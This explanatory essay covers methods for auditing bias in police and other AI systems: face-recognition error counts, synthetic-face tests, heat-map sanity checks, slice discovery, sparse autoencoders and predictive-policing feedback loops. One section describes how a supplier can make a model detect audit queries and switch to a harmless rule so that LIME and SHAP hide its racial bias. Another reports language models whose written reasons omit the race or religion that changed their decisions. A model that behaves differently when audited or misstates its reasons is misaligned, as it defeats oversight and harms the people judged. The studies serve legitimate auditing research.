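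Results since the restart also look good. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports a company announcement that the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. If every false match was discovered and the scans were independent, the true false-match rate is probably below one in 118,000. But zero errors, or four, are too few to show how errors divide between groups.

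These records also don't show whom the system missed. Officers told the ethics committee that they could not determine this, according to minutes published by ecda. The force reviewed what happened after past alerts and found no sign of a disparity between groups in alerts, interventions or arrests. That review could easily miss the bias that Cambridge reported. Suppose 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past. The system flags 60 of the Black people and 46 of the white people, and officers arrest half of each group flagged. The arrest rate per alert is 50% for both groups, even though police have arrested 30 Black people and 23 white people. An auditor would need to know how many people from each group on the watchlist had walked past to detect this bias.

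Only a test with people of known identity can show how many people a system misses, and such a test can take place in the street or in a laboratory. The University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a 'Wild West'* calls testing in real conditions an important opportunity, but criticises earlier British trials for ignoring the effects on the people scanned. London's police ran ten "operational" trials between 2016 and 2019 that searched for people who were actually wanted. The Chelmsford test also took place during a real deployment, but it used actors, which at least made it possible to count the misses.

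### Testing with artificial faces

Researchers can also address the shortage of volunteers by generating artificial people. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, did this for 18 ancestry groups in the November 2026 study. The study was about forensic face comparison, in which an expert compares a suspect's photograph with a picture from a crime scene.

Geradts used image generators to make a passport photograph for each person, and a second program checked that each face fitted its description. Another generator placed each person in 13 everyday scenes, such as a shop or a street at night. Geradts then degraded these pictures into CCTV stills with faces about 64 or 32 pixels wide, and simulated video from six kinds of camera. Eight face recognition systems compared the resulting 689,484 pairs of images. For each type of picture, Geradts chose a threshold at which one in 1,000 pairs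 of different people matched, and counted errors by group.

The groups hardly differed on passport photographs, but they did on video. There, a commercial system that forensic laboratories use had a false match rate for Indonesian faces 2.5 times its average, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 3.7, and a rate for Afro-Caribbean faces twice its average. For 15 of the 18 groups, all seven systems with complete results deviated from the average in the same direction.

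Geradts concludes that the most accurate system was not the fairest. The table compares AdaFace KP-RPE, a recent open-source system, with the commercial one. The first two columns give a penalty for misleading likelihood ratios, so lower is better. The last column shows how far apart the most overstated and most understated groups were when the same conversion from score to likelihood ratio was used for everyone.

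| System | Penalty, CCTV stills | Penalty, video | Difference between groups, video |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaFace KP-RPE | 0.115 | 0.362 | 6.5-fold |
| Commercial system | 0.127 | 0.347 | 4.5-fold |

AdaFace KP-RPE was the most accurate of the eight systems on CCTV stills but had the largest difference between groups on video. The commercial system was slightly more accurate than AdaFace KP-RPE on video, and also fairer. The results therefore support Geradts's advice that a laboratory should not assume an upgrade has removed a bias. They give less support to the idea that accuracy and fairness generally conflict.

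A bias measured on artificial faces may come from the generator instead of the face recognition system. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidate faces for looking too much like another face in the set, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. A generator that makes one group's faces too alike will cause false matches in that group whichever system compares them. Geradts therefore repeated the tests on three collections of real faces. The table shows false match rates relative to the median group in FairFace and the average group in the other two collections.

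| Collection | White | Black | Indian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FairFace, commercial system | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Balanced Faces in the Wild, six open systems | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1.70 |
| Racial Faces in the Wild, six open systems | 0.13 | 1.63 | 1.14 |

White faces had by far the fewest false matches in all three collections. The group with the most varied between collections, and in two of them Black faces were no worse than typical. A police force can therefore use artificial faces to find out that a product probably favours white people, but they are much less reliable for identifying which other group is worst off.

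### What poor pictures do to the difference

In Geradts's tests on real faces, most of the difference between groups was present before the pictures were degraded, and poor quality made it somewhat larger. With seven open-source systems, the highest group's false match rate on ordinary FairFace photographs was 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest group's, rising to 3.2 to 3.9 times after Geradts degraded the photographs to CCTV quality. On Racial Faces in the Wild, the ratio went from 6–19 to 9–20. NIST also finds large differences in good photographs. These results make it doubtful that bias appears only when pictures get worse, as Geradts's tests on artificial faces suggest, so the lack of bias found in artificial passport pictures is little reassurance.

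Poor pictures harmed recognition itself far more. With false matches held at one in 1,000, the commercial system missed 13% of true matches in good-quality scenes, 17% in CCTV stills and 44% in video. According to evidence submitted to the UK Parliament, benchmark tests use unrealistically good pictures compared with those from surveillance. Even within the National Physical Laboratory's sunny footage, the recognition rate varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, a much wider range than the 88% to 91% across ethnic groups.

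These experiments also differ from police practice in how they set the threshold. Geradts chose a new threshold for each type of picture, while a police force usually keeps the same one in all lighting. Bad pictures can lower everybody's scores, so that at a fixed threshold the system misses more people and raises fewer false alerts. They can also raise scores, which has the opposite effect. Essex blamed all four of its false alerts on poor photographs that staff had loaded into the system, and the supplier has since made the software reject such photographs automatically. That should prevent some false alerts, but the system can no longer recognise anyone whose only photograph is rejected. If the filter rejects more photographs from one group than from another, it will create a new difference in recognition rates, which won't show up in a test that uses only good portraits on the watchlist.

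## Can explanations reveal a bias nobody suspected?

Supporters of explanation methods hope to find biases that error counts miss because nobody thought to record the group affected. A 2022 experiment tested this directly, with mostly bad results.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

Researchers can judge whether an explanation has found a shortcut only if they already know what the shortcut is, so Adebayo and colleagues planted their own. They trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They gave the training pictures of a single class a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty, so a network could pick out that class without using the bones.

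A network might still have ignored the tag, so the team gave each one a spurious score:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{pictures that move to the tagged class once they have the tag}}{\text{untagged pictures that the network had put in another class}}$$

If adding the tag moves 90 of 100 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

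The team then made heat maps for both kinds of network, using gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. Guided Backprop computes a version of the gradient that discards negative values while passing back through the network. The team compared the maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean a weak resemblance, and scores above 0.75 mean a strong one.

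From these comparisons they calculated three measures:

- Detection of a known signal compares a spurious network's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag. High scores are good.
- Cause for concern compares a spurious network's map of an untagged picture with a normal network's map of the same picture. High scores are bad, because an auditor who didn't know about the tag would see nothing unusual.
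- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of a tagged picture. High scores are bad here too, because the normal network seems to rely on the tag when it doesn't.

The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Known signal: tag | Known signal: blur | Cause for concern: tag | Cause for concern: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
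| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The maps highlight the tag fairly well when the auditor knows about it and chooses a picture that contains it. They hardly highlight the blur, even when the auditor is looking for it.

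Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to an unknown tag. Their evidence is clearest for Guided Backprop, which has a cause-for-concern score of 0.75. The other three methods score below 0.4, so for those methods the spurious and normal networks' maps did differ. But two normal networks trained separately might differ just as much, and a real auditor has no normal version of the network to compare against. A simpler reason to expect failure is that a map can't mark a tag that isn't in the picture.

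The false alarms are at least as worrying. On the dog photographs, the team also compared the normal network's maps with the ideal map that marks only the tag. The gradient map scored 0.76 for the normal network, which ignored the tag, and 0.71 for the network that relied on it, so an auditor who saw either map would have blamed the tag.

The team also tried TCAV, which measures how much a chosen concept raises a class's score. When tested specifically for the tag and the stripes, TCAV detected both with fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but it detected the blur less reliably. When the team tested only the bones and joints that a radiologist would examine, the results for spurious and normal networks were too similar to tell apart.

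Influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on an answer, also pointed to the tag only when the test picture had one. In that case, more of the top-ranked training pictures had tags too. But more of them also came from the correct class, which researchers usually take as a sign of a good network, so someone who relied on that measure would have trusted the spurious network more.

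### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Explanations could still be useful if people notice things that these measures miss. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

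| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious network. The explanations lowered its rating only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People who saw influential training pictures also gave the normal network a 3, so those pictures reduced trust in it just as much.

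Even among people warned about shortcuts, only those who saw TCAV scores rated the spurious network poorly. Those who saw only predictions still gave it a 4, so a warning does little good unless people can also test for shortcuts.

### What carries over to security systems

None of these networks worked on surveillance footage. The closest security equivalent is a violence detector, which also sorts pictures into fixed classes. A caption that one make of camera prints in the corner could act like the hospital tag, and a cheap lens could act like the blur. In the earlier example, the detector trained on dim street footage used darkness as a shortcut. Darkness is probably more like the blur than the tag, because it covers the whole scene and a map would have no particular spot to mark. An auditor who suspected darkness would do better to brighten the clips and see whether the scores fell.

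The results are weaker evidence about face matching, which has no fixed classes. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test the methods researchers have since designed to explain a match.

The experiment was easier than a real audit in that the planted signals controlled the networks' answers almost completely, whereas a real proxy may shift a threat score only slightly. But it was also harder, because police auditors already know to check for race, sex and age. The failure therefore matters most for features that nobody would think to check, such as a type of headgear or the look of one estate's stairwells.

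### Maps that ignore the network

Some heat maps fail for the more basic reason that they depend very little on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and made new maps each time. A map that explains what the network has learned should become unrecognizable. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but Guided Backprop maps stayed almost the same even after every layer had been randomized.

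With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. The map's values had changed a lot, because the positive and negative ones no longer fell in the same places, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed this.

The team also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The 2018 paper compares such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network, and the two look very similar. This similarity may also explain why Guided Backprop later did so well at finding a known tag but produced so many false alarms, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the network uses it.

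*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the check depends on the pictures used. When a picture contains one obvious object, a good map and a useless one may both mark it. The study therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. This weakens the case against that method, but an auditor still has to run the check on the kind of footage the police use.

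Even a method that passes the check can give a wrong explanation. Grad-CAM passed in 2018, but Zhang and Günther later found that it could attribute a face match to the wrong part of the face.

### How a supplier could hide a bias

So far, nobody has been trying to deceive the auditor. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest supplier could do so. LIME and SHAP depend on altered versions of an input, which often look unlike real ones. Adding random noise to a criminal record, for instance, can produce somebody with minus half a previous conviction. A supplier can train a second classifier to recognise such records and build a product that switches between two rules:

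$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered} \end{cases}$$

Here f is the biased rule and ψ is a harmless one. The product applies f to real people's records. LIME and SHAP query it mostly with altered records, to which it applies ψ, so their explanations attribute its decisions to harmless features.

Slack and colleagues tried this on the records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data. Their biased rule, a single line of code rather than a neural network, labelled every African American defendant high risk and nobody else. The harmless rule used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature as most important for every defendant in the test set. In one example, race had a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 after. The attack was less effective against SHAP, but it still removed race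 from the top rank for 84% of the defendants.

The attack has limits. A product built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so it can help an auditor to use a method that the supplier didn't expect. The attack also depends on recognising altered records reliably, which may be easier with pictures than with criminal records because a grey patch over somebody's hands is easy to detect.

Counting outcomes by group would immediately expose this product's bias, so the deception works only on auditors who rely on explanations alone. On real records, the version built to fool LIME gave exactly the same answers as the openly racist rule, labeling every African American defendant high risk.

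The experiment proves that such deception is possible, but it doesn't show that any supplier has tried it. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later proofs that a supplier can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post hoc explanations and does not inspect the model directly. There has been some progress on defence. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the 2019 attack and tests a measure called AXE, which scored correct explanations above manipulated ones.

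### Confirming a suspicion

Defenders of explanation methods can accept most of this and still argue that explanations can confirm a suspected bias, even if they cannot reveal an unsuspected one. The 2022 experiment partly supports them. Heat maps marked the tag in pictures that contained it, and people who had a warning and TCAV scores turned against the spurious network. Adebayo and colleagues advise auditors to use pictures that contain the suspected signal and to ask about the class that the signal would favour.

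For a shop detector, that means choosing pictures of people in headscarves and checking what raises the "suspicious" score. A heat map alone would be weak confirmation, because the maps often marked a tag that the network did not use. The auditor should also run a counterfactual test that changes only the headscarf.

Defenders can also point to biases that explanations have uncovered. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) cites a well-known image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) took a more systematic approach in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. They looked for concepts that recurred in a sound classifier's explanations and had people check them, which revealed that a classifier was using laughter to predict applause. The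 researchers knew what there was to find because they had controlled which sounds occurred together, but the method did not require that knowledge.

If explanations are better at checking suspicions of bias than at producing them, auditors need another source of suspicions. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is an attempt to supply one.

### Searching for the groups that fail

One source is the network's own mistakes. Software for error slice discovery searches test results for groups of inputs, called slices, on which a network does unusually badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines a slice as a group that satisfies:

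$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss} \mid \text{slice}] > \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] + \epsilon$$

The average loss in the slice must exceed the overall average by at least a margin ε. The pictures in the slice should also have something in common, so that a person can make sense of it. The search needs pictures the network wasn't trained on, because a large network makes few mistakes on its training pictures.

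Slice discovery doesn't require anyone to list the groups beforehand. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes it as more useful than methods that test named concepts when the relevant attributes are unknown. The algorithm that found Indian men in turbans among face embeddings worked similarly, but it grouped faces by similarity instead of by errors.

The usual procedure is to cluster the failures and then describe each cluster in words. The descriptions can be useless to an engineer trying to fix the problem, as in *HiBug2*'s (2025) example, "a photo of setup by banana". A cluster can also be too broad. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which builds its groups from concepts people can recognise, points out that failures on men with blond hair may be separate problems with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks.

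Surveillance software often has to find people or objects in a picture, and it can miss somebody or report something that isn't there. *GH-ESD* (2025) covers both kinds of error. It starts from a hypothesis, such as "person in shadow", scores how well each part of a picture fits it, and checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves. This suits camera footage better than simply dividing people into those inside and outside a group, because shadow is a matter of degree.

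Searching many subgroups for bias can turn up differences that are due to chance. Suppose a face search system has a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 3% for everybody, and software examines 1,000 subgroups with 50 searches each. By chance alone, about four subgroups will have six or more false matches, an apparent FPIR of at least 12%. An auditor who reported them would be accusing an unbiased system of bias. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore argues that the search for candidates must be separate from the test that confirms them. In 50 new searches, each of those four subgroups would have only a 0.4% chance of again having six or more false matches.

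Slice discovery requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so it suits face matching better than threat scores, which have few confirmed errors to cluster. Like a table of error rates, it also doesn't show why a system fails.

*Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for shortcuts in software that classifies encrypted network traffic, a security task whose inputs are data packets rather than camera footage of people.

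### Features that nobody named in advance

Suspicions can also come from examining the inside of the network. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal numbers as a longer list of features, have revealed a "bindi" feature in a face recognition network. Enthusiasm for them has since declined. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using these features did no better than classifiers using the original numbers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made the research a lower priority after such results.

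Peng and colleagues argue that the disappointing tests all started with a known concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Simpler methods handle that well, and sparse autoencoders lose some information when they rewrite the numbers. Sparse autoencoders have an advantage when nobody knows which concept to look for, because they produce a list of concepts that people can search. Once someone finds a promising concept, they can label data for it by hand and test it directly, so an unreliable feature does little harm. If Peng and colleagues are right, sparse autoencoders have the opposite strengths to the methods in the 2022 experiment, which worked best on signals the auditor already suspected.

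The best evidence on race comes from healthcare. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge notes through two small language models and searched for the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In both models, this feature responded to phrases like "African American". It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. The researchers started from race, an obvious bias to suspect, but the feature revealed associations they had not specified.

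To test whether the feature affected decisions, they artificially turned it up and asked the models whether each of 500 patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The test shows that the feature can change an answer, but not how often it does so for ordinary notes.

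Labels for such features can also mislead. In one of the models, the feature whose official label was about vehicle repairs often responded to heart valve replacements. A police auditor who relied on labels from general text could misread a feature in the same way.

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a case in which counting outcomes would have revealed nothing. They gave a language model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. Approval rates were the same, but the model's internal numbers for the two groups moved further apart from layer to layer. The researchers then pushed those numbers in the direction of the difference:

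$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\mu$$

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, μ is the average difference between the groups and α is the strength of the push. Pushing white applicants' numbers towards those of Black applicants reversed nearly all the decisions at some layers, while the opposite push did little. In another model, the opposite push had the larger effect.

It is debatable whether this is a hidden bias, and "vulnerability" is a better term. Without a push, the model treated both groups alike, and even the weakest push in the experiment was five times the natural difference between the groups. Another language model rewrote the mortgage model's instructions in a way that made it discriminate against Black applicants without asking it to. A system that passes a test could therefore fail after someone changes its settings. An attempt to trace the difference to particular features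 with sparse autoencoders failed.

### Reasons that leave out race

Language models can also write out their reasons before they answer, and these written reasons seem the easiest kind of explanation to audit. The studies so far cover hiring, loans and university admissions, not policing, and most of the models tested date from 2025.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job applicants to interview. With simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. Removing names would not have solved the problem, because the models also reacted to proxies such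 as membership of a historically Black college's alumni network.

The researchers examined 63 résumés for which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. None of its written explanations mentioned race or sex. If a police force used a language model to rank tips from the public, a supervisor who read only the model's explanations could miss the same kind of bias.

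Comparing decisions on paired applications exposed the bias, but the researchers still had to choose what to vary. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that choice:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might affect decisions.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of an application, one with more of the feature and one with less.
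3. The model under test decides on both versions, over hundreds or thousands of applications.
4. The software reports a feature if it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the model's reasons cite it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The software makes the statistical test stricter as the number of proposed features grows, because testing many features can produce false findings of bias.

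In one loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion with the same finances, or about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. Its explanations rarely mentioned religion. Instead, they described the same level of debt as acceptable in one case and too high in the other.

Across seven models, the software found the race and sex biases that Karvonen and Marks had identified by hand. It also found some that nobody had listed, including preferences for Spanish speakers in hiring and for formally written loan applications. Most of the hiring effects were between 3 and 5 points. A preference for formal writing could easily act as a proxy for education or nationality, but Arcuschin and colleagues leave users to decide whether a preference is unfair.

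They also tested the software on biases they had planted, much as in the 2022 experiment. It caught 34 of the 40 that they had told a model not to mention in its reasons. The heat maps did far worse with an unknown tag, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Written applications are also easier to edit than pictures. Even so, the software rejected 42% of the proposed features because the edits changed something else as well, and the same approach would probably have to reject more on camera footage.

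The software can test only the ideas that the first language model generates, unless people add their own. A police auditor would already have some good ones from complaints, wrongful arrests and the officers who review the alerts.

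## Can bias be measured when the record of threats is itself biased?

Auditors can check a face matching system against known correct answers, but they rarely have such answers for a threat score. For a score that predicts crime, the usual substitute is police records of arrests or reported crimes, which depend partly on police decisions. A model trained to treat arrests as a stand-in for crimes learns the errors in those records, a problem researchers call label bias. The model can then repeat those errors and still pass an audit that uses the same kind of records.

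### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Two hypothetical districts each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom are offenders. The police record 20% of the offenders in district A and 40% in district B, so the records contain 20 offenders from A and 40 from B. A model trained on these records estimates a risk of 2% for people in A and 4% for people in B.

If nothing changes, next year's records will contain 20 and 40 offenders again, and the predictions will look perfect. Statisticians call such a model calibrated, because 4% of the people with a predicted risk of 4% appear in the records. But the true figure is 10% in both districts, so the model underestimates the risk in both and predicts a difference between them that doesn't exist.

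Collecting more records would not help, because they contain only a product:

$$\text{recorded rate} = \text{offending rate} \times \text{share of offenders recorded}$$

District B's 4% could mean that 10% of people offend and 40% of offenders are recorded, as here, or that 20% offend and 20% of offenders are recorded. In the second case, B would have twice as many offenders as A. Both cases produce identical records, so no test that uses only the records can tell them apart.

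Comparing error rates by group can make a perfect detector look biased. Suppose a detector flags all 100 offenders in each district and nobody else, but police records include only 20 of the offenders in A and 40 in B. Judged against those records, 80 of its flags in A and 60 in B look like false alarms. Its apparent false positive rate is 80 out of the 980 people with no recorded offence in A, or 8.2%, and 60 out of 960 in B, or 6.3%. An auditor would conclude that the detector was biased against district A, when the real difference is that the police catch fewer of A's offenders.

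Any type of model has this problem if its developers train and test it on arrests, whether it is a neural network, COMPAS or a short checklist.

### How a crime gets into the records

Patrols are only one source of uneven records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that somebody has to report a crime and the police then have to record it. Victims or witnesses make about 80% of reports, and police at the scene make about 6%. Bias can enter at either step. The paper cites research on Kensington, which found that the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

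Missing crime records can leave people with too little police protection, whereas critics of predictive policing usually object to over-policing. Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, tested this with HAGEN, a neural network that predicts where crimes will occur. They deleted some of Chicago's crime records from chosen areas and compared the network's errors with those it made on the full data. They counted a predicted crime missing from the records as potential over-policing, and a recorded crime that the network missed as potential under-policing. They then divided these errors among ethnic groups according to each group's share of an area's population.

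Deleting records from Black-majority areas generally reduced predicted over-policing of Black residents and increased predicted under-policing. This is partly expected, because a network given fewer crime records for an area will predict fewer crimes there. But deleting battery records from Hispanic-majority and white-majority areas also changed the results for Black residents considerably, so gaps in one area's records can affect people elsewhere.

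The experiment measures how sensitive the network is to missing records, not how biased policing in Chicago is. Jiang and colleagues deleted records at random within each area, although real under-reporting is not random, and they had to treat the original records as complete. They acknowledge that nobody has a true count of crimes for these areas.

An auditor can at least look for odd patterns in the records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas, but does not claim to estimate the crimes missing from the records. An unusual area deserves a closer look, but if similar areas all have the same gap in their records, the comparison will miss it.

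### When scores decide where officers go

Biased records can do more harm if they determine where the police look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send their only officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that colour.

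If the officer in the example starts with 20 red and 40 black balls and is equally likely to find crime on a visit to either district, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 20 and 40. The average of that distribution is one third. District A has only about a 0.5% chance of ending up with at least half the patrols, although equal crime would justify half. The officer keeps finding more crime in B because they go there more often, so the original imbalance looks correct.

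The gap widens if officers also record crimes more readily in one district. When somebody adds a new ball, the probability that it is for district A is:

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

Here n is the number of balls and λ is the chance that a visit produces a record. B now has 67% of the balls, so if λ is twice as high in B, the next new record has an 80% chance of coming from there. B's share keeps growing until it gets nearly every patrol. Ensign and colleagues show that even a small difference in λ has this effect. If officers find crimes on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to another, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second.

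That is the worst case, because the only data come from patrols. Residents also report crimes in districts that no officer visits. The table uses drug crime estimates from Oakland, California, to show the effect of adding their reports. Each figure is the share of patrols that go to the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents when the police divide their time between it and one other neighbourhood. I calculated the final column from the paper's formula.

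| Other neighbourhood | Correct share for the busiest neighbourhood | Officers' discoveries only | Discoveries and residents' reports, weighted equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second busiest | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Chosen at random | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that residents' reports do not remove the error, but the reports do shrink it to between 3 and 5 percentage points. The feedback loop is therefore much more dangerous for crimes that officers mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, than for burglary. This assumes that residents report the same share of crimes everywhere.

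The team also simulated PredPol, a commercial product that forecasts crime by place. It is a statistical model, not a neural network, and it treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks:

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

The predicted rate in area r is a background rate μ plus a boost from every past incident. θ sets the size of the boost and ω sets how quickly it fades. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the predictions varied widely and did not settle on the correct split.

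Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the incidents that officers discover. If 90% of patrols go to area A and the rest to area B, the police drop 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. If officers made 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and found a crime on half of them, they would discover 45 incidents in A and 5 in B, and keep about 4.5 from each. In the simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the correct split, though they were still noisy.

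The remedy assumes that an officer's discoveries reflect the true crime rate. If districts A and B have equal crime but officers record it twice as readily in B, the corrected urn settles at one third for A and two thirds for B. The remedy stops the gap from growing but cannot remove the initial bias.

Simulations can have the same weakness as the models they test. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which covers Baltimore, assumes that every crime is recorded and acknowledges that this is untrue. It also lists as a limitation that the systems' bias might reverse direction over longer periods.

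Some evidence from the field points against a strong effect. In a randomised trial of predictive policing in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found no significant difference in arrests by race between the treatment and control conditions. This suggests that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than they already were, but the trial can't establish that arrests were fair to begin with.

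### Drug records and drug surveys in Oakland

Measuring bias when police records are themselves biased requires evidence about crime that the police did not collect. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which a representative sample of Americans report their own drug use. They combined it with a synthetic population of Oakland, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square.

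Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents than in areas outside them. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although their estimated drug use was about the same.

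They also simulated a feedback loop by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated on the places it had already chosen. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how such a loop works but not how strong it is in Oakland.

PredPol objected to Lum and Isaac's study by saying that the company does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use the company's actual predictions. Both are fair points about the product, but in its objection PredPol accepts that drug records are a poor guide to drug crime, which is what Lum and Isaac set out to show.

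Lum answered other objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, including the objection that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data did include drug incidents without an arrest, and that the article had simplified the description.

A more serious objection is that the survey estimates show where drug users live, while police records show where officers find drugs. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not selling. That only partly answers the objection, because officers are more likely to see drug use on a street corner than in a living room. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) addresses the problem by using several baselines from the same survey, including days of use,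 days of purchase and days of purchase in public. Still, outdoor drug use seems very unlikely to account for most of a 200-fold difference.

The comparison works because a survey of drug use exists. The US also surveys crime victims, but Lum and Isaac point out that this survey gives national estimates, so it cannot be used to detect bias in one city's records. Someone auditing a burglary forecast would need a large local survey.

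### Comparing arrests with reported crimes in Chicago

In 2022, researchers at the University of Chicago compared two kinds of police data. They had built a model that forecasts violent and property crime about a week ahead, in squares roughly 1,000 feet across. It links many small statistical models and is not a conventional neural network. For a typical square, it assigns a higher risk to a day with a crime than to a day without one about 90% of the time.

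The researchers modelled arrests separately, then raised the crime rate in the model by up to 10%. Predicted arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones. The researchers concluded that police move resources towards wealthier areas when crime goes up.

Comparing arrests with reported crimes removes some of the reporting problem. If there are t crimes, residents report a share s of them, and the police make an arrest for a share a of the reports, then:

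$$\frac{\text{arrests}}{\text{reported crimes}} = \frac{t \times s \times a}{t \times s} = a$$

The unreported crimes cancel out, provided that people's willingness to report does not change when crime rises.

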